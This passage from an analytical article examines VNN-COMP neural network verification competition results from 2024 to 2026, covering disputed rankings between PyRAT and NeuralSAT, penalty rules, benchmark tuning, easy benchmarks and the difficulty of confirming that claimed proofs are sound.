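Penalties for wrong answers also seem to have been applied inconsistently, which affects both tables. Under the rules, a tool that claims to have proved a property should receive a penalty if another tool has a valid counterexample. On TLL Verify Bench, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and CORA each proved 15 properties and refuted 17. NeVer2 received full marks for 23 proofs and 9 refutations, so at least eight of its answers contradict theirs.

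NeuralSAT benefited in the same way on a smaller scale. Its 89 credited proofs on CIFAR-100 include two for properties that α,β-CROWN refuted. One possible explanation is that the counterexamples were borderline. In *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, Wu (2025) told participants that some inputs violated a property on one machine but not on another. The organizers responded by publishing two sets of results for 2025 as well, one of which allows a small numerical tolerance. If NeuralSAT's two proofs were wrong, the penalties would lower its score by about 21 points, and it would still rank second.

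### Why two teams say they came second

PyRAT's developers and NeuralSAT's developers both claim second place in 2024, and each claim has a published table behind it.

CEA-List's *PyRAT's successful performance in a formal verification competition* places the institute's tool third in 2023 and second in 2024. The 2024 placing matches the original table. The report's overview of the tools takes its placings from the same table, with PyRAT second and NeuralSAT eighth. The article does not mention the organizers' correction and may predate it.

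Duong and colleagues put NeuralSAT second and reproduce the corrected table, citing the appendix. They label the table "updated results" but do not say why the organizers updated it or that NeuralSAT was eighth in the original, which appears in the main part of the competition report.

The corrected table better shows what the two tools can do, because NeuralSAT received no credit in the original for hundreds of correct answers. The original is the better record of what the teams submitted by the deadline. NeuralSAT's files broke a published rule, and part of its corrected score has no documented origin.

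## What do the competitions show about the state of complete verifiers?

The best verifiers seem to be converging on one design, which computes linear bounds on a graphics processor and splits the problem by branch and bound. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) observed this in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. NeuralSAT's search learns clauses, but the tool still fits this description because it computes its bounds on a graphics processor, and Duong and colleagues count it among the branch-and-bound tools. PyRAT competed without a graphics processor in 2024 and 2025 but used one in 2026.

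The organizers describe neural network verification as an open problem in their reports for 2024, 2025 and 2026, so they do not think this design has solved it.

### NeuralSAT in 2025 and 2026

NeuralSAT came second again in 2025, with 1,430.2 points out of a possible 1,600. α,β-CROWN won with 1,566.9 and PyRAT came third with 1,228.4. Seven tools finished, and Marabou and NeVer2 were not among them. Duong and Nguyen co-wrote the organizers' report for that year, and Nguyen also co-wrote the next year's.

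The 2026 competition was much larger, with 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues give these results for the top five:

| Rank | Tool | Score (of 2,400) | Instances solved (of 3,373) | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |

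Vibecheck was new. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

NeuralSAT lost all its points on two benchmarks because of penalties. It received 86 penalties on safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers, and 8 on SoundnessBench, which tests whether verifiers produce false proofs. If the 86 penalized safeNLP answers had each scored 0, NeuralSAT would have had 1,814.7 points, about one more than PyRAT. The organizers did not publish this recalculated score.

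Both reports link to the same version of NeuralSAT, so the software may not have changed since 2025. But the organizers have let such entries go out of date before.

### Scores and coverage

A benchmark score of 100 means only that no other tool did better. In 2024, α,β-CROWN scored 100 on every regular benchmark but left a quarter of the CIFAR-100 instances unsolved. It also scored 100 on the vision transformers in the extended track, where it solved fewer than half of the instances. The percentages below are the share of instances each tool solved, from Brix and colleagues for 2024 and Ladner and colleagues for 2026.

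| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN, 2024 | α,β-CROWN, 2026 | NeuralSAT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 74.5% | 80.0% | 68.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 87.0% | 88.5% | 68.0% |
| Vision transformers | 42.0% | 61.5% | 31.5% |

α,β-CROWN wins every year, but its progress on the two image benchmarks has been slow. In 2026 it refuted 36 of the 45 traffic sign properties. Proofs matter most, however, and no tool proved any of these properties in 2023 or 2026.

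In a larger test of coverage, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers with recent methods that make networks easier to verify, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 properties for each, with a 1,000-second limit per property. About 5% of the 60,000 runs timed out, including 14% of the runs for one network. A new benchmark in 2026 used 60 of these properties, chosen to include many hard ones. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of them within the competition's limits, and NeuralSAT solved 20.

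Making networks easier to verify also makes them less accurate. Kaulen's networks for CIFAR-10, a set of pictures in ten classes, correctly classify about 57% of unaltered test pictures. α,β-CROWN could certify only about 35% of the pictures when every color value may change by up to 8 steps out of 255.

### What the tools actually verify

Most competition properties cover a small region around one input. Metaroom, for example, tests whether an image classifier keeps its label when a camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimeter or turns by 0.00025 degrees. The vision transformer properties allow each color value to change by one step out of 255. Those transformers have two or three layers and correctly label only about 60% of ordinary test images.

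The safeNLP benchmark also tests only a small part of a language system. Each network has only about 4,000 parameters, and a proof does not cover the separate language model that turns sentences into numbers. A new paraphrase could fall outside the verified box of inputs.

Whether a verifier can handle a network depends on more than the network's size. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet16, which has 138 million parameters, and NeuralSAT proved 15. Some of these properties allow only one pixel to change, while others allow every pixel to change. But NeuralSAT has no score on LSNC-ReLU, a benchmark about the stability of a flying robot's controller, even though the benchmark's network has only 275 parameters.

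The tools can handle much larger regions when a network has few inputs. The cersyve benchmark contains safety certificates for control systems, and the property must hold in every state the system can be in. These networks have two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT solved all 12 instances.

### How much does tuning matter?

Teams may choose different settings for each benchmark, as α,β-CROWN's team does, but NeuralSAT's developers use the same settings throughout. To find out how much this matters, Duong and colleagues reran the 12 regular benchmarks from 2024, which contain 340 networks and 2,058 properties, on their own machine with a limit of 500 seconds per instance. They compared a new version of NeuralSAT with the 2024 version and ran α,β-CROWN with both its competition and default settings.

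| Version | Proved | Refuted | ACAS Xu solved | Metaroom solved | CIFAR-100 solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, tuned | 1,298 | 982 | 100% | 98% | 77.5% |
| NeuralSAT, new | 1,296 | 981 | 100% | 98% | 76.5% |
| NeuralSAT, 2024 | 1,201 | 973 | 100% | 98% | 64.5% |
| α,β-CROWN, default | 892 | 954 | 60.8% | 0% | 71.0% |

There are more answers than properties, presumably because one property can apply to several networks. Duong and colleagues report that tuned α,β-CROWN solved 88.8% of instances overall and the new NeuralSAT solved 88.7%. These figures seem too low, because they count the 180 instances of the CORA benchmark as 360. If CORA is counted as 180 instances, both tools solved about 95%.

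α,β-CROWN lost 406 proofs when run with its default settings, but 338 of these were on just three benchmarks: nn4sys, Metaroom and ACAS Xu. It scored 0% on Metaroom, without finding even an easy counterexample, which suggests that it failed to run properly there. On CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and safeNLP, α,β-CROWN with default settings still solved more instances than the 2024 version of NeuralSAT. The rerun therefore shows that a newcomer should not rely on α,β-CROWN's defaults, but it doesn't establish that tuning explains the tool's strength on large image classifiers.

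NeuralSAT avoids tuning by making some of the same choices automatically. It selects its bounds and search method based on the structure of the network and the property. The new version also saves memory on networks with many outputs by checking several output conditions at once with looser bounds, which raised the number of TinyImageNet instances solved from 145 to 182. For small, fully connected networks, it now tries to solve the problem directly as a mixed-integer program before starting the DPLL(T) search, which raised the number of safeNLP instances solved from 1,018 to 1,059. The developers already knew these benchmarks, so the rerun does not test how NeuralSAT performs on unfamiliar problems.

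The time limit is another reason to be careful with this test, which one competitor designed and ran. Duong and colleagues tried several limits and settled on 500 seconds because it gave scores similar to the competition's. The official limits were 100 seconds on CIFAR-100 and 20 seconds on safeNLP, and a longer limit hides differences in speed.

The organizers' own runs in 2026 show a wider gap:

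| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN, rerun | NeuralSAT, rerun | α,β-CROWN, 2026 | NeuralSAT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 155 | 153 | 160 | 137 |
| TinyImageNet | 183 | 182 | 177 | 136 |
| nn4sys | 194 | 194 | 194 | 121 |

α,β-CROWN's developers had improved it by then, but that cannot explain why NeuralSAT solved fewer instances than in its developers' test. Shorter limits and a slower machine probably do. NeuralSAT without tuning comes close to the best tool when it has plenty of time, and falls behind on these benchmarks when it does not.

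The rules still let teams tune their tools separately for each benchmark, although in both 2025 and 2026 the organizers suggested less tuning in future competitions.

### Engineering and easy benchmarks

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer think engineering matters perhaps as much as new ideas. In their experience, the new ideas in research papers often do not make a tool faster or more useful in practice. They point to details that papers tend to leave out, such as supporting more kinds of layers and using the hardware well. Neuron stabilization, one of NeuralSAT's main improvements for 2024, takes fewer than 100 lines of code.

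Vibecheck's second place supports them. Its developers combined mostly known techniques, including bound propagation, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a graphics processor, though they think their version of branch and bound may be new. After two months of AI-assisted programming, Vibecheck ranked above every established tool except α,β-CROWN.

The NeuralSAT team also thinks the competition's benchmarks are often easy for its tool, and looks for harder ones. Linhan Li and Nguyen proposed their own benchmark, ReluSplitter, because they found that many existing instances were either too easy or too hard to tell modern verifiers apart. Their program rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has fewer stable neurons, which makes the property harder to prove. This did make problems harder for NeuralSAT, which solved 108 of the 120 instances in 2026, while α,β-CROWN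 and Vibecheck solved all of them.

Independent evidence suggests that many instances are easy. Kaulen entered a deliberately minimal tool, SuperSimple, which runs an attack and then computes bounds without splitting the problem. It solved 1,551 of the 3,373 regular instances, or 46%, on a machine without a graphics processor. More than half of these were on safeNLP. SuperSimple also solved 149 of the 150 instances in a malware detection benchmark, as many as NeuralSAT. But it proved nothing on CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet, which exclude images this easy to verify.

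A high total can therefore hide a lack of progress on hard problems. Weighting every benchmark equally does not solve this, because the same benchmark often contains both easy and unsolved instances.

### Can users trust a claimed proof?

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but checking a proof requires confirming that the verifier's cases cover every possibility and that the bounds in each case are correct. The competition does not require tools to provide a record that would make this possible. It accepts a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

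Under this rule, a tool can receive credit for unsat answers it hasn't proved. SobolBox, from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, samples inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs and answers unsat if none of them breaks the property. Its developer describes these answers as unsound because the search could miss a violation, though they are probably right. In 2026 SobolBox received credit for 204 of them, and it scored 100 on both TLL Verify Bench and LinearizeNN.

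The 2026 vision transformer results also need confirmation. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, received credit for proving all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT finished tenth overall and solved fewer than a quarter of the CIFAR-100 instances. The transformer benchmark's designers had removed most properties with counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools. Marabou's perfect score on it in 2023 turned out to be unsound. ACT's score is therefore not good evidence that it has a better method for transformers, though it may have one.

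SAT ReLU is one of two newer benchmarks that test soundness directly. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester made it by turning 100 random logic formulas into small networks. Half the formulas have a solution and half do not, and the correct answers are known in advance. NeuralSAT got all 100 right, as did α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and a new tool called Bright.

SoundnessBench, which the α,β-CROWN team designed, contains hidden counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find, so a verifier with a bug may claim a proof where a violation exists. On the 60 instances, α,β-CROWN answered 59 correctly and received one penalty, while NeuralSAT answered 27 correctly and received 8 penalties. The published scores do not show whether these penalties were for false proofs, which the benchmark was built to expose, or for invalid counterexamples.

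NeuralSAT's 86 penalties on safeNLP look more like rejected counterexamples, although the organizers do not give a cause. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each refuted 662 of the 1,080 properties. NeuralSAT's 573 accepted counterexamples and 86 penalties total 659, almost the same number. The organizers had also tightened their check that year. In 2025, apparently with the same software, NeuralSAT received at most 17 penalties on the whole regular track, which included safeNLP.

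### Rounding errors and new rules

The stricter check was a response to rounding errors. Because of these errors, Kaulen and colleagues had scored the 2025 competition twice, once with no tolerance and once with a tolerance of one millionth. NeuralSAT came second both times, but it scored 1,430.2 without the tolerance and 1,360.1 with it. With the tolerance, the organizers accepted other tools' borderline counterexamples to twelve properties that NeuralSAT had been credited with proving, so those twelve proofs counted as errors.

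Such a tolerance can change the problem being solved, because a property may hold exactly as written but fail under slightly looser limits. A proof and a counterexample could then both be right. To deal with this, the 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to meet its condition exactly but allow its output to miss the required violation by up to 0.0001. A tool still earns its points for a counterexample that misses by this little, but the organizers do not use it to penalize another tool's proof.

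This makes the scoring fairer but doesn't make the proofs exact. Ladner and colleagues note that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, whereas the organizers' reference program also rounds its results. A proof about the idealized network may therefore not hold for the program a user runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) addresses this problem by checking the code that implements a network. It introduces 912 verification problems written in C and tests eight general software verifiers on them. The networks have up to 170,000 parameters, far fewer than VGGNet16.

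The organizers also introduced VNN-LIB 2.0, a new version of the language in which benchmark designers write properties. The old version has no precise grammar, so each team wrote its own parser and the tools accepted slightly different files. The new version has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers, and it can also express properties that involve several networks. Every regular benchmark in 2026 came in both versions, and the organizers aim to move fully to the new one in 2027. Teams can now run the evaluation system on their own servers before they submit.

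Even after these changes, an output failure like the one that put NeuralSAT last in the original 2024 table can still put a verifier last. Agate, a new verifier by David Shriver, had a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid. It received 955 penalties in 2026 and finished last with 0 points, despite 254 credited proofs.

To check soundness more strictly, the organizers plan to explore scoring tools against known answers where these exist, and in the longer term want to require a checkable proof for every unsat answer. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer are among the researchers developing methods to generate and check such proofs, but no competition through 2026 required proofs.
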